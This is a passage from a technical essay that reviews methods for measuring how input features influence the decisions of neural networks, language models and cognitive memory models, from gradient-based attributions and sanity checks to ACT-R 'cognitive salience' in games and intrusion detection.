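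A low leave-one-out score therefore shows that the response didn't need a passage, but the model may still have used it. High scores can also be misleading. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* expresses each positive removal effect as a share of their total and credits a passage whose share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. If one passage out of ten had a minute positive effect and the others had none, its share would be 100%. Anyone reporting shares should also report the size of the effects.

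### Slopes, curvature and chains of reasoning

Liu's group designed Jacobian Scopes to get more out of a single backward pass. Before it predicts the next token, a language model produces a list of numbers, y, from which it calculates a probability for every possible token. The influence of token t is:

influence of t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖, where Jₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ

Jₜ is a table of slopes that shows how each number in y responds to each number representing token t. The vector v picks out the aspect of the output to explain. In the Semantic Scope, v stands for one particular next word. In the Fisher Scope, it is the direction in which a small change to y would most alter the whole set of probabilities. In the Temperature Scope, it is the direction that makes the model more or less confident. A backward pass gives vᵀJₜ for every token without building the full table, which would take a lot of computation.

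In one example, the Semantic Scope traced a prediction that someone was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South". The Fisher Scope is more useful when several continuations are equally good. When Llama-3.2 translated Dante's "mondo", it gave a high probability to "world", and the influence came mainly from the matching Italian word. For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the influence came from several Italian words.

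Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They replaced the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. The best Scope did clearly better than the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task and worse in one, while the remaining result was inconclusive. The margins were often small. When Llama-3.2 1B predicted the last word of a passage, the Fisher Scope scored 1.32, compared with 1.28 for gradient times input, 1.19 for integrated gradients and 0.26 for a random choice of tokens. The older method did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where integrated gradients scored 1.34 and the Fisher Scope 1.20. Using a gradient method at all seems to matter much more than which one is used, and the best choice may depend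 on the network.

Pramanik and colleagues think slopes are not enough. Their Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution, or HETA, scores each token as:

attribution = M × (½S + ½I)

M is the token's share of the attention-weighted paths that lead to the predicted token, so a token with no such path scores zero. Researchers dispute whether attention weights are a good guide to influence. S measures curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change as the token's numbers change. I measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. The group used the one-half weights in its experiments.

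Gradients miss influence where the output is flat, as they did with the income ceiling, and integrated gradients can miss it too. The group's example is an output that stays at 0 until the sum of two features passes 2, F = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2). If both features are 0 and the baseline is −1 for both, integrated gradients are 0 because the output is flat along the whole line between the two points. Yet raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. This is a fair objection to using slopes, but it isn't a reason to prefer curvature, which is also zero where the output is flat. Only a large enough change to the input would reveal the influence.

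HETA did very well in the group's tests. On one measure of how much the output changes when tokens are disturbed according to their scores, it reached 10.3 on GPT-J, while the best of nine other methods reached 2.05. HETA probably has some advantage in a test like this because it computes its scores partly by masking tokens. It is slow and needs a lot of memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the group computed curvature in only the last six layers.

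The researchers also made 2,000 texts, each with a story passage, a science-book passage and a question about the science. A good method should give credit to the science passage. HETA scored 4.80 on GPT-J, the next-best method 3.60 and integrated gradients −0.34. The published formula subtracts one share of the credit from another, so scores shouldn't exceed 1, and these figures are hard to interpret except as a ranking. Two other language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, marked the relevant words. Their labels show what a reader would need to answer the question, which may not be what the network used. For example, one question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, and a network that learned the answer in training may not need the passage.

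Reasoning models raise a further problem, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that most methods add up the prompt's direct influence on the answer and ignore what reached the answer through those steps. Their framework, CAGE, starts by applying an ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and everything the model has written so far. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then passes influence back along every path to the prompt. If W is the table of direct influences, the table of total influences is:

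W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one intermediate step and then an answer. The direct influence on the answer is 0.1 from the first sentence, 0.3 from the second and 0.6 from the step. The direct influence on the step is 0.9 from the first sentence and 0.1 from the second. The first sentence's total influence on the answer is therefore 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the second's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. Direct influence alone would have wrongly ranked the second sentence above the first.

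Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems into which they had inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." Every original sentence should get credit, so they measured the proportion that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved on the direct method in 17 of 20 comparisons. With leave-one-out as the underlying method, for example, it raised the proportion from 0.237 to 0.420 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The best result in the test was 0.635. The target may partly explain the low scores, because a faithful attribution would score lower if the network relied on one sentence four times as much as another.

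CAGE also won all 80 comparisons in the main deletion tests, which remove sentences in order of their scores and measure how much the probability of the response falls. Its main drawback is that it ignores negative influence. If the applicant's good income made the word "refuse" less likely, CAGE would assign the income no influence on that word. Walker and Ewetz say that negative values make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph, and they found that allowing them made the attributions less faithful. They also say that the graph is an abstraction and does not describe the network's internal computation.

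### Randomising the network

Each of these methods did well in its designers' tests, but so did earlier methods that later proved to have serious faults. In 2018, a group at Google Brain proposed a simple way to catch some of these faults. An attribution is supposed to describe a particular network, so it should change if someone destroys what the network has learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they compared the new influence map with the original. In another test they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. If a map of a medical scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the original map can't have explained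 how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. The test was failed by guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers destroyed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any learning. People had liked these maps because they were sharp and seemed to show the object.

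With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores changed, and the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost immediately. Shapes can remain visible partly because black pixels score zero against a black baseline whatever the network has learned, which preserves the outline of a white digit on a black background.

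*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a good defence of the failed methods by showing that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a good map of a trained network may well look like an outline of the object, and so may a map of a random network. The paper therefore uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passes too. Binder and colleagues (2023) object to how similarity is measured. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), they found that similarity can stay deceptively high because some of the input's structure survives when the network is randomised from the top down.

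The test is still used in 2026, with more care about how the maps are compared. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism and keeps the test as one diagnostic among others. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a new method's maps for trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected hardly overlapped. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the result can depend heavily on the similarity measure. After randomisation, one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, but the overlap between their top tenths of regions was only 0.109, about what chance would give. The same paper treats two other methods' strong results on deletion tests with caution because, by some measures, their maps changed so little after randomisation.

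Failing the test is a good reason to doubt a method, at least for images like those in the test, but passing is much weaker evidence for it. A program that turned the network's parameters into a meaningless pattern would pass, because its output would change whenever the parameters did.

### Deleting features and retraining

Deletion tests check more directly whether the top-ranked pixels influence a network's output. If they do, blanking them out should reduce the network's accuracy more than blanking out other pixels. But the network may fail simply because it was not trained on photographs full of grey holes.

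Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information the network needed was still there, so most of the drop must have occurred because the damaged photographs were unlike those the first network was trained on.

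The ROAR method, short for "remove and retrain", removes the supposedly important pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures how well it does. A small experiment on artificial data showed that this can expose a bad ranking of features. Only 4 of the 16 features in the data carried information, and the researchers removed features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been a good one, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

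On three collections of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for many noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions without squaring them, did not help.

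ROAR tests a new network, so these results don't show that gradients are worse than random guesses about the original one. Suppose a credit network relies on income, and someone removes income from every file. A new network may learn to estimate income from job title and postcode and do nearly as well. That would show that the files held redundant information, but the original network could still have relied completely on income. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both points and argue that a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed features were informative to the original network, but that no fall is ambiguous. Measuring accuracy at several levels of removal can help, since it should drop sharply once the last redundant copy is gone.

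*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) raises a different concern, that the scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is. This bias might explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels. The 2018 ranking of methods is therefore less certain than it seemed, although the basic finding about damaged photographs still holds.

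Retraining is rarely practical for large language models. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each altered collection of photographs, which would take too much computation for a model that takes weeks to train. The recent tests by Liu, Pramanik, Walker and their colleagues all alter the input without retraining the network, so they are open to the old objection that such inputs are unnatural. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this objection by repeating their test with a neutral filler token in place of zeros. ReAGent, one of the methods in Walker and Ewetz's comparison, partly addresses it by filling gaps with likely words predicted by another language model. Testing without retraining also has an advantage, because an inspector wants to know about the network the bank uses, and retraining produces a different one.

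### When methods disagree

People who apply several methods to one network often get different rankings, which Krishna and colleagues (2022) called the disagreement problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that they found LIME, SHAP and gradient methods gave substantially different attributions for the same trained model, and that practitioners could not reliably resolve the differences. *XALIGN* (2026) adds that data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues described such disagreement as common in their everyday work.

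Methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong, because they may answer different questions, as the house and guarantor examples showed. *Cited but Unused* found a similar pattern when it compared methods on real language models: they fell into groups according to the quantity they measure, regardless of the techniques they were derived from. *XALIGN* accordingly treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

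*GRANITE* (2026) counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they address the same behaviour and the same type of influence, and differ because of how they fill in missing features or handle features that interact. It then looks for regions of the data where such explanations agree. For example, if two methods agree about applicants with high incomes but not about those with low incomes, the features probably interact or depend on each other among the low-income applicants.

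Some disagreement comes from the models, not the methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* uses SHAP throughout and finds that models making the same predictions can still get different attributions depending on their type. This fits with the instability that Caraker and colleagues found when they retrained models with correlated features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests that attributions should include some measure of uncertainty from training, but describes how to do this as an open question.

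Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine several of these precautions in studying programs that learn to play video games. They add up the influence scores of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and track the totals as training proceeds. They call the result an "attention profile", though it measures influence. They use the same set of images for every measurement, so any change must come from the network. They repeat their main results with other attribution methods, then alter the game to see whether the program's play changes as expected from the scores. Such checks used to be rare. A 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues, which they cite, found that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims they made from maps of influence scores.

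### Tests with a known answer

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are right, so researchers also build problems where they know which features matter. Hooker's 16 features are one example. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* puts a digit and a shape in the same image and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The two networks' maps should mark different objects, and they did. This is strong evidence because neither network can name its object without using it, although the test is much easier than most real uses.

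Language models are harder to test this way. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls the evaluation of attributions for open-ended text "inherently ill-posed", because nobody has a definite record of what caused each sentence. For generated biographies, it instead matches the wording of each sentence to facts in the prompt. But a match shows only that the fact appears in both places, and the model could have learned the person's birthplace from its training data. This is less of a problem for the arithmetic problems of Walker and Ewetz, since a model is unlikely to have memorised how many apples someone bought. Even there, we know only which sentences are needed to solve the problem, and a model might get the right result in some other way.

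### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Testing a method on examples can't settle whether it will work on the next network, and a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues rules out any general guarantee for complete and linear methods. One reason, as the score x(2 − x) showed, is that completeness ties the attribution to the score's difference from its baseline value, regardless of the slope at the actual value.

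The reverse can also happen. Suppose two lenders score applicants only on income, and the baseline is an applicant with none. The lenders might agree on the score of every applicant who earns around 40,000 and differ only on the baseline applicant's score. The attributions for someone earning 40,000 would then differ, even though the advice to that person should be the same.

The theorem extends this to many features, on two assumptions. One is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. The other is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and in another way further off. Ordinary neural networks are. The theorem then says that for any test based on the attribution of that feature:

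specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a test based on the attribution is guaranteed to detect the score's sensitivity to income 80% of the time when it exists, the test's guaranteed rate of correctly reporting no sensitivity cannot exceed 20%. Ignoring the attribution and answering "sensitive" at random in 80% of cases would do as well.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that attributions can also fail outside the worst case. First, they show that even in a very simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and checked the attributions by varying one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method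 was close to guessing.

A better defence is that these methods are meant to divide up the difference between an actual case and a baseline, not to predict what happens when an applicant earns a little more. The theorem doesn't show that they divide it wrongly. I would accept this defence only from people who use the methods for that purpose, and many people use them for other purposes.

Despite the theorem, most methods correctly recover the behaviour of a model that is a weighted sum, and a gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests scoring groups of features together. It proves that when some features are correlated, attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions, but attributions to groups can succeed. For the lender who required both a house and a guarantor, the pair would get one score.

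The most dependable way to test a feature's influence is to run the model many times. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an inspector wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five runs at random values would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. But if ten features can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the inspector needs roughly 20,000 runs to reach a 90% detection rate, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

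## How can a cognitive model measure salience?

An inspector can run a bank's program on thousands of altered applications, but a human lender given the same test would tire, remember earlier versions of the form, and soon guess what the inspector was looking for. The inspector also can't compute a gradient for her decisions. One solution is to measure influence in a surrogate model that imitates her choices. Somers and colleagues calculate such a measure, which they call *cognitive salience*, from a model of human memory.

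The memory model comes from ACT-R, a general theory of human thinking written as a computer program. Cognitive salience uses only the part that simulates the recall of facts and events. It also borrows from *instance-based learning* (Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere, 2003), the theory that people often decide by recalling similar situations and what came of them. For example, a lender reading an application remembers similar applicants and expects the new one to turn out as they did.

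### Predicting a choice from memories

The first step is to store past decisions as *instances*. Each instance pairs the features of a situation with an outcome, which may be a payoff or just the choice made. For the lender, an instance could hold an applicant's income, debt and guarantor, along with 1 for "approved" or 0 for "refused". Researchers *trace* a person or program by filling the model's memory with that decision maker's choices instead of the model's own. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) describes tracing people this way, so that each prediction draws on the participant's actual choices and what happened after them.

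When a new case arrives, the model gives each instance i a match score:

Mᵢ = Bᵢ + μ × Σₖ Sim(xₖ, mᵢₖ)

Here xₖ is the value of feature k in the new case, mᵢₖ is its value in the stored instance, and Sim measures how similar the two values are. In ACT-R's usual convention, Sim is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise, so a mismatch lowers the score. The mismatch penalty, μ, controls how much a mismatch lowers it.

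Bᵢ is the instance's base activation, which makes recent and frequent experiences easier to recall. PyIBL's *Internals*, the documentation of a program for building such models, gives it as:

Bᵢ = ln Σ t^(−d)

The sum runs over every occasion on which the instance occurred, t is the time since that occasion, and d is the rate of forgetting, often ½. When d is ½ and time is measured in days, an occasion four days ago adds ½ to the sum and one from yesterday adds 1. The full model also adds random noise to the match score, but the derivation below leaves out this noise. Somers's group dropped the base activation when imitating neural networks because there is no reason to expect a trained network to forget this way.

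The model then turns the match scores into recall probabilities:

Pᵢ = e^(Mᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(Mⱼ/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how strongly recall favours the best match. When τ is low, the closest instance has nearly all the recall probability, and increasing τ spreads more of that probability to other instances, even poor matches.

Finally, the model combines the stored outcomes, oᵢ, in a process called *blending*. In its general form, blending looks for the value V that fits the recalled outcomes best. For ordinary numbers this means minimising Σ Pᵢ(V − oᵢ)², and the answer is a weighted average:

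V = Σᵢ Pᵢoᵢ

If the memories of approved applicants have a combined recall probability of 0.7, the model predicts approval with a value of 0.7. *Masking Behaviors in Epidemiological Networks with Cognitively-plausible Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that statisticians call this kind of calculation a kernel smoother. Blending also has the same form as a language model's attention-weighted average of information from different words, though psychologists used blending first. The resemblance is mathematical, and a high recall probability doesn't mean that anyone looked at or thought about the memory.

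### Differentiating the prediction

Cognitive salience is the slope of V with respect to a feature of the new case. It is the same idea as a gradient in a neural network, applied to the memory model.

Changing xₖ slightly changes how well each instance matches. Write sᵢₖ for the slope of Sim(xₖ, mᵢₖ) as xₖ increases, so that instance i's match score changes at the rate μsᵢₖ. The recall probabilities must still add up to 1, so an instance gains probability only if its match improves faster than average. To get the exact rate, take the logarithm of Pᵢ:

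ln Pᵢ = Mᵢ/τ − ln Σⱼ e^(Mⱼ/τ)

and differentiate both sides with respect to xₖ:

∂Pᵢ/∂xₖ = (μ/τ) × Pᵢ × (sᵢₖ − Σⱼ Pⱼsⱼₖ)

The stored outcomes don't depend on the new case, so the slope of V is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its outcome:

salience of feature k = (μ/τ) × Σᵢ Pᵢ × (sᵢₖ − Σⱼ Pⱼsⱼₖ) × oᵢ

Somers and colleagues printed this formula in 2019 without the final oᵢ, the outcome. That version can't be right, because it would give every feature of every decision a salience of zero. Deviations from an average always add up to zero when they are weighted by the same probabilities that produced the average. In 2020, Cranford, Somers and colleagues included the outcome in *Cognitive Salience of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making*, and the documentation of PyACTUp, a program that calculates salience, includes it too. A 2024 paper by some of the same researchers omits it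 again. All these papers report nonzero saliences, so the omission is probably a misprint, not an error in the calculations.

Suppose a lender remembers two loan applicants, with income measured on a scale from 0 to 1. One had an income of 0 and was refused (outcome 0), and the other had an income of 1 and got the loan (outcome 1). Similarity is minus the distance between two incomes, both memories have the same base activation, μ is 1 and τ is 0.25. A new applicant has an income of 0.6.

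The similarities are −0.6 to the refused applicant and −0.4 to the approved one. Dividing by 0.25 gives −2.4 and −1.6, and the recall probabilities come to about 0.31 and 0.69. The prediction is therefore 0.31 × 0 + 0.69 × 1, or 0.69. As income rises, the new applicant becomes less like the refused one (slope −1) and more like the approved one (slope +1). The average slope is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, so the salience of income is:

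(1/0.25) × [0.31 × (−1 − 0.38) × 0 + 0.69 × (1 − 0.38) × 1] ≈ 1.71

Raising the income from 0.6 to 0.61 should then raise the prediction by about 0.017, and recalculating the prediction confirms this.

A feature can have zero salience even when it alone determines how readily each memory is recalled. Suppose the lender had approved both earlier applicants. The prediction is then 1 whatever the new income, and the salience of income is 4 × [0.31 × (−1.38) + 0.69 × 0.62] = 0. The lender still recalls the richer applicant more than twice as readily as the poorer one, but because both were approved, the prediction is the same whichever one the lender recalls.

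The measure also inherits the weakness of gradients. This table shows what happens in the original example as the new applicant's income changes:

| Income | Prediction | Salience | Change in prediction from an income of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 1.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.96 |

For the applicant with an income of 0.95, income accounts for almost all of the prediction when she is compared with an applicant who has no income. Yet income has its lowest salience in her case, because one memory dominates the prediction and a slight change in her income would not alter that.

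Yes-or-no features make the problem worse. If the only possible incomes were 0 and 1, an applicant at 1 would match the approved memory exactly. Distance has a sharp corner there, so it has no single slope. PyACTUp lets the modeller supply a value and suggests that zero is often a good choice. With zero, the salience is 0.07; with the slope just below the corner, it is 0.14. Yet switching income from 1 to 0 would move the prediction from 0.98 to 0.02. For yes-or-no features, it seems better to flip the feature and recalculate the prediction, which is easy with the memory model.

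The size of a salience score also depends on the modeller's settings. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1, with the same memories, lowers the salience of an income of 0.6 from 1.71 to 0.50. The score depends on units as well. A slope per pound is a thousand times smaller than a slope per thousand pounds, so features can only be ranked meaningfully once they are on comparable scales. PyACTUp rescales the scores for each decision so that their squares add up to 1, which helps in comparing features within a decision but removes information about how much they mattered altogether. If a decision has only one feature, its rescaled salience is always 1 or −1, however small its effect, unless the original score is exactly zero.

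### Explaining what programs do

Somers and colleagues first applied the method to a neural network that had learned a small task in the strategy game StarCraft II. The network moved a soldier to one of two beacons, a green one worth few points or an orange one worth more. Touching either beacon ended the attempt. When the green beacon blocked the direct path to the orange one, the network always clicked on the orange beacon, so the soldier walked into the green one, which a good player would have walked around.

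The researchers stored 20 examples of the network's play. Each recorded the network's internal activity and its action, along with whether a green beacon was present, whether an orange beacon was present and whether the green one was blocking. In a blocking case, the surrogate correctly predicted that the network would go for orange. The presence of the orange beacon had the largest salience for that choice, while the green beacon had a small negative salience and "blocking" had a larger negative one. The researchers took these saliences, together with the lack of any detour, as a sign that the network had not formed the concept of blocking.

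The salience scores don't support that conclusion very well. A network that couldn't tell blocking from non-blocking cases would act the same in both, so "blocking" should have had a salience near zero, not one larger than the green beacon's. Perhaps the odd result is an accident of having only 20 memories.

Better evidence comes from an earlier study of the same task, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues' *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture* (2018), which did not use salience. The researchers gave the memory model an expert's actions, including "go around" for blocking cases, and had it recall the instance with the most similar network activity. If the network had distinguished blocking from non-blocking cases, the model should have recalled the right action for each. Instead, it selected "go around" in 64% of blocking cases and 51% of non-blocking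 cases. A separate analysis grouped the network's activity into clusters and found one for green alone, one for orange alone and a third in which blocking and non-blocking cases overlapped completely.

This check used the network's own activity, so it is more convincing than the surrogate's scores. But the researchers took that activity from a layer they chose partly because it was insensitive to screen position. That layer determines whether to click, and another part of the network determines where. Whether one beacon blocks another depends on their positions, so information about blocking could have been present elsewhere in the network. A more direct test would have been to move only the green beacon out of the way and observe the network's outputs.

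The 2019 paper also describes a test with a known answer. The researchers planted three faults in a program that loads supplies onto a drone for lost hikers. The program always loaded food, always loaded communications equipment and never loaded water, regardless of what the hiker needed. The memory held all 16 combinations of needs and their results. The researchers then asked about a hiker who needed food and first aid but not water or communications.

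The surrogate predicted values of 1 for food, 1 for communications, 0 for water and 0.68 for first aid. The predictions alone would not have exposed the water fault, because this hiker didn't need water. The salience scores did, because no need had any influence on the loading of water, and the scores for food and communications were around 10⁻⁸, which is probably rounding error. For first aid, the needs for the other three supplies had saliences near zero, as they should in a part of the program that worked properly.

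Here the method gave the right diagnosis, but the test was easy. The program's faults made some outcomes identical in every memory, so the formula had to return zero, as it did for the lender who approved everyone. The zeros were informative only because the memory covered every possible case. If it had contained only hikers who needed water, the need for water would have had a salience of zero even for a loader that worked perfectly, because the outcomes would still have been identical. Records of real decisions often have gaps like this; a bank, for example, may have almost no experience of lending to people convicted of fraud.

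In a third example, the researchers traced a network that flew a drone through a forest and asked which columns of its forward view influenced its next move. Columns with trees at the drone's height had high salience, while the one clear column had little. They suggest that the drone was avoiding danger more than seeking safety. This interpretation is hard to assess because they numbered the 15 possible movements and blended the numbers, rounding the result, 6.8, to movement 7. Averaging makes sense for payoffs, but the average of "sharp left" and "sharp right" may be "straight ahead", a move that none of the memories contain. Renumbering the movements could also change the saliences.

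Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided this difficulty by giving each possible move its own yes-or-no outcome. In their game, a player crosses a grid to reach a goal guarded by a predator. A clever player can lure the predator away by standing still for one turn at a distance of two steps, then slip past it. The researchers recorded 500 games by a network and 500 by an expert human player from their own team, and built a surrogate for each player from 80% of the data.

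On the rest, the surrogates predicted about 85% of the network's moves and 75% of the human's. When the surrogates played the game, both reached the goal 94% of the time, compared with 100% for the network and 98% for the human. In the network's surrogate, the angle to the goal was most salient just before the pause, and the distance to the predator had far more influence on the choice to stand still. This fits the strategy. The researchers said they expected similar saliences for the human's surrogate, but they published only those for the network's.

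### The Insider Attack Game

Cranford and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply cognitive salience to an experiment on people. They noted that the most salient feature, in their sense, may not be the one people attend to most. In their experiment, the Insider Attack Game, participants played a dishonest employee who attacks computers for points over four rounds of 25 trials. On each trial, they chose among six computers, two of which were guarded. They could see each computer's reward for a successful attack, penalty for getting caught and probability of being guarded.

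After choosing, players received a message about whether a guard was watching. An all-clear was always true, but a warning was a bluff about half the time. Players could then attack, or withdraw and score zero points. The game's designers set the rate of bluffing so that attacking after a warning earned zero points on average, and they assumed that a rational player would withdraw in that case. Warnings appeared on two-thirds of trials, so such a player would attack on only a third of trials, but people attacked on about 80%.

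An instance-based model that learned from its own experience in the game reproduced this well. Across trials, its average attack rate had a correlation of 0.73 with the human rate and a typical error of 4 percentage points. It also reproduced the variation among people. About 40% of participants, and a similar share of model runs, attacked on at least 95% of trials. Cranford and colleagues then calculated saliences in the model runs.

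For the choice of computer, the saliences of reward, penalty and guard probability converged within a few trials and then declined together. This makes sense because the designers had balanced the three features so that every computer was worth the same. Small differences in salience between runs were still associated with different choices. In runs where penalty was the most salient feature, the model tended to choose computers with higher penalties, which also had higher rewards.

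As the researchers predicted, a warning had less salience for the decision to attack in the aggressive runs, those with attacks on at least 95% of trials. But from the second round onwards, an all-clear had more salience in the aggressive runs than in the cautious ones. Whether aggressive attackers gave the message less weight therefore depended on whether it was a warning or an all-clear.

Salience is a summary of what the model retrieves from memory, and the model never uses it, so it cannot affect decisions by changing the retrieval, as Cranford and colleagues write. Based on the formula, the result for warnings may have a simpler explanation. When a feature has only two values, its salience depends on the recall probabilities of two groups of memories and on the difference between their average outcomes. If a run happened to do well when it attacked despite early warnings, the average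 outcome in its memories of warnings would be nearly as good as in its memories of all-clears. That early luck would give warnings little salience, because the difference between the groups would be small, and would also lead the run to keep attacking.

### Comparisons with other measures of influence

In *A Novel Approach to Intrusion Detection Using a Cognitively-Inspired Algorithm* (2024), Thomson, Cranford and colleagues moved from modeling people to analyzing computer networks, using the memory model to separate normal traffic from nine types of attack. The model was right about 70% of the time with one example of each attack and nine of normal traffic, and about 83% of the time with 50 examples of each attack. That is impressive for so little training, but a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached nearly 96% after training on the full dataset.

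They then loaded the whole training set into memory and calculated saliences for 5,000 test cases. The feature "dload", the rate at which data came back from the destination, had too much influence when the model wrongly reported an attack, and "sttl", a setting in the sender's data packets, had too little. The random forest also ranked "sttl" first. But its second most important feature, the number of bytes sent, was not among the memory model's top 20. Thomson and colleagues found this puzzling because the two methods confused similar types of attack, but two classifiers can make similar mistakes while relying on different features.

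In *Investigating Cognitive Salience and SHAPley Values for Model Explainability in Intrusion Detection* (2025), Thomson, Cranford and Lebiere compared cognitive salience with SHAP on three intrusion datasets. They traced the decisions of other classifiers so that cognitive salience could explain a program without access to its internals. They report that this method calculates saliences almost in real time and handles large problems better than the version of SHAP designed for decision trees. They also discuss cases where the two measures differ.

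SHAP and cognitive salience inevitably differ in some ways, because SHAP divides up a change from a baseline, while cognitive salience is a slope. With only one feature and a baseline of 0, the Shapley value is the last column of the income table. As income goes from 0.6 to 0.95, this value rises from 0.67 to 0.96, while the salience falls from 1.71 to 0.21. Another difference is that SHAP can be applied to the classifier itself, while cognitive salience is measured on an imitation of it.

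### From the surrogate to the decision maker

A surrogate can predict every choice correctly and still give the wrong account of what influenced those choices. The earlier program reads the land registry's record of home ownership but not the matching box on the form. Someone who traces it will store both features, with the same values in every memory. If the surrogate treats the two features alike, their similarities change at the same rate, so the formula must give them equal salience. More records won't help unless they include cases where the registry and the form differ.

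An inspector can create such a case and run it through a program, but testing a person requires an experiment. Much of this work remains to be done for the Insider Attack Game, where the salience analysis used the model's own runs and did not trace individual participants. The close match to human attack rates shows that the model accounts well for how often people attacked. It gives much weaker support to claims about which features influenced them, because another model might produce the same rates from different weights.

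Tracing does bring the model closer to a particular person. Thomson and colleagues describe other work on the game in which researchers fed each participant's experiences into the model as they played, and its predictions improved until they accounted for 95% of the variation in attackers' decisions (r² = 0.95). This is strong evidence that the model can predict people's choices, but it doesn't directly show what was salient to them.

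Participants' own reports also provide some evidence. In a related experiment, about 23% of those who attacked on at least 95% of trials reported ignoring the warnings. The 2020 paper's conclusion overstates this finding by describing aggressive attackers as tending to report that they ignored the signal, when more than three-quarters of them didn't. A model without the warning feature also predicted aggressive attackers better, which is more useful evidence because it compares two accounts of the same people's behaviour.

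Cranford and colleagues called for experiments on people to validate the model's results. None appears to have followed, and the intrusion studies compare one calculation with another. To test the model, researchers could trace each participant for the first two rounds, calculate how salient warnings are in that person's surrogate, and then remove the warnings from a random half of the later trials. If the saliences describe the people, participants with low saliences should change their behaviour least when the warnings disappear.

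## How is influence on a person's decision measured, and when is it called attention?

Psychologists were fitting surrogates to people's choices long before anyone traced those choices with a memory model. Their usual surrogate is much simpler, just a weighted sum of the features, and they call the method *policy capturing*. A researcher shows someone a series of cases whose features vary, records the judgements, and finds the weights that best reproduce them. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, take the formula from the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik:

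J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + βₙCₙ

J is the judgement, each C is a feature of the case, and each β is that feature's *decision weight*.

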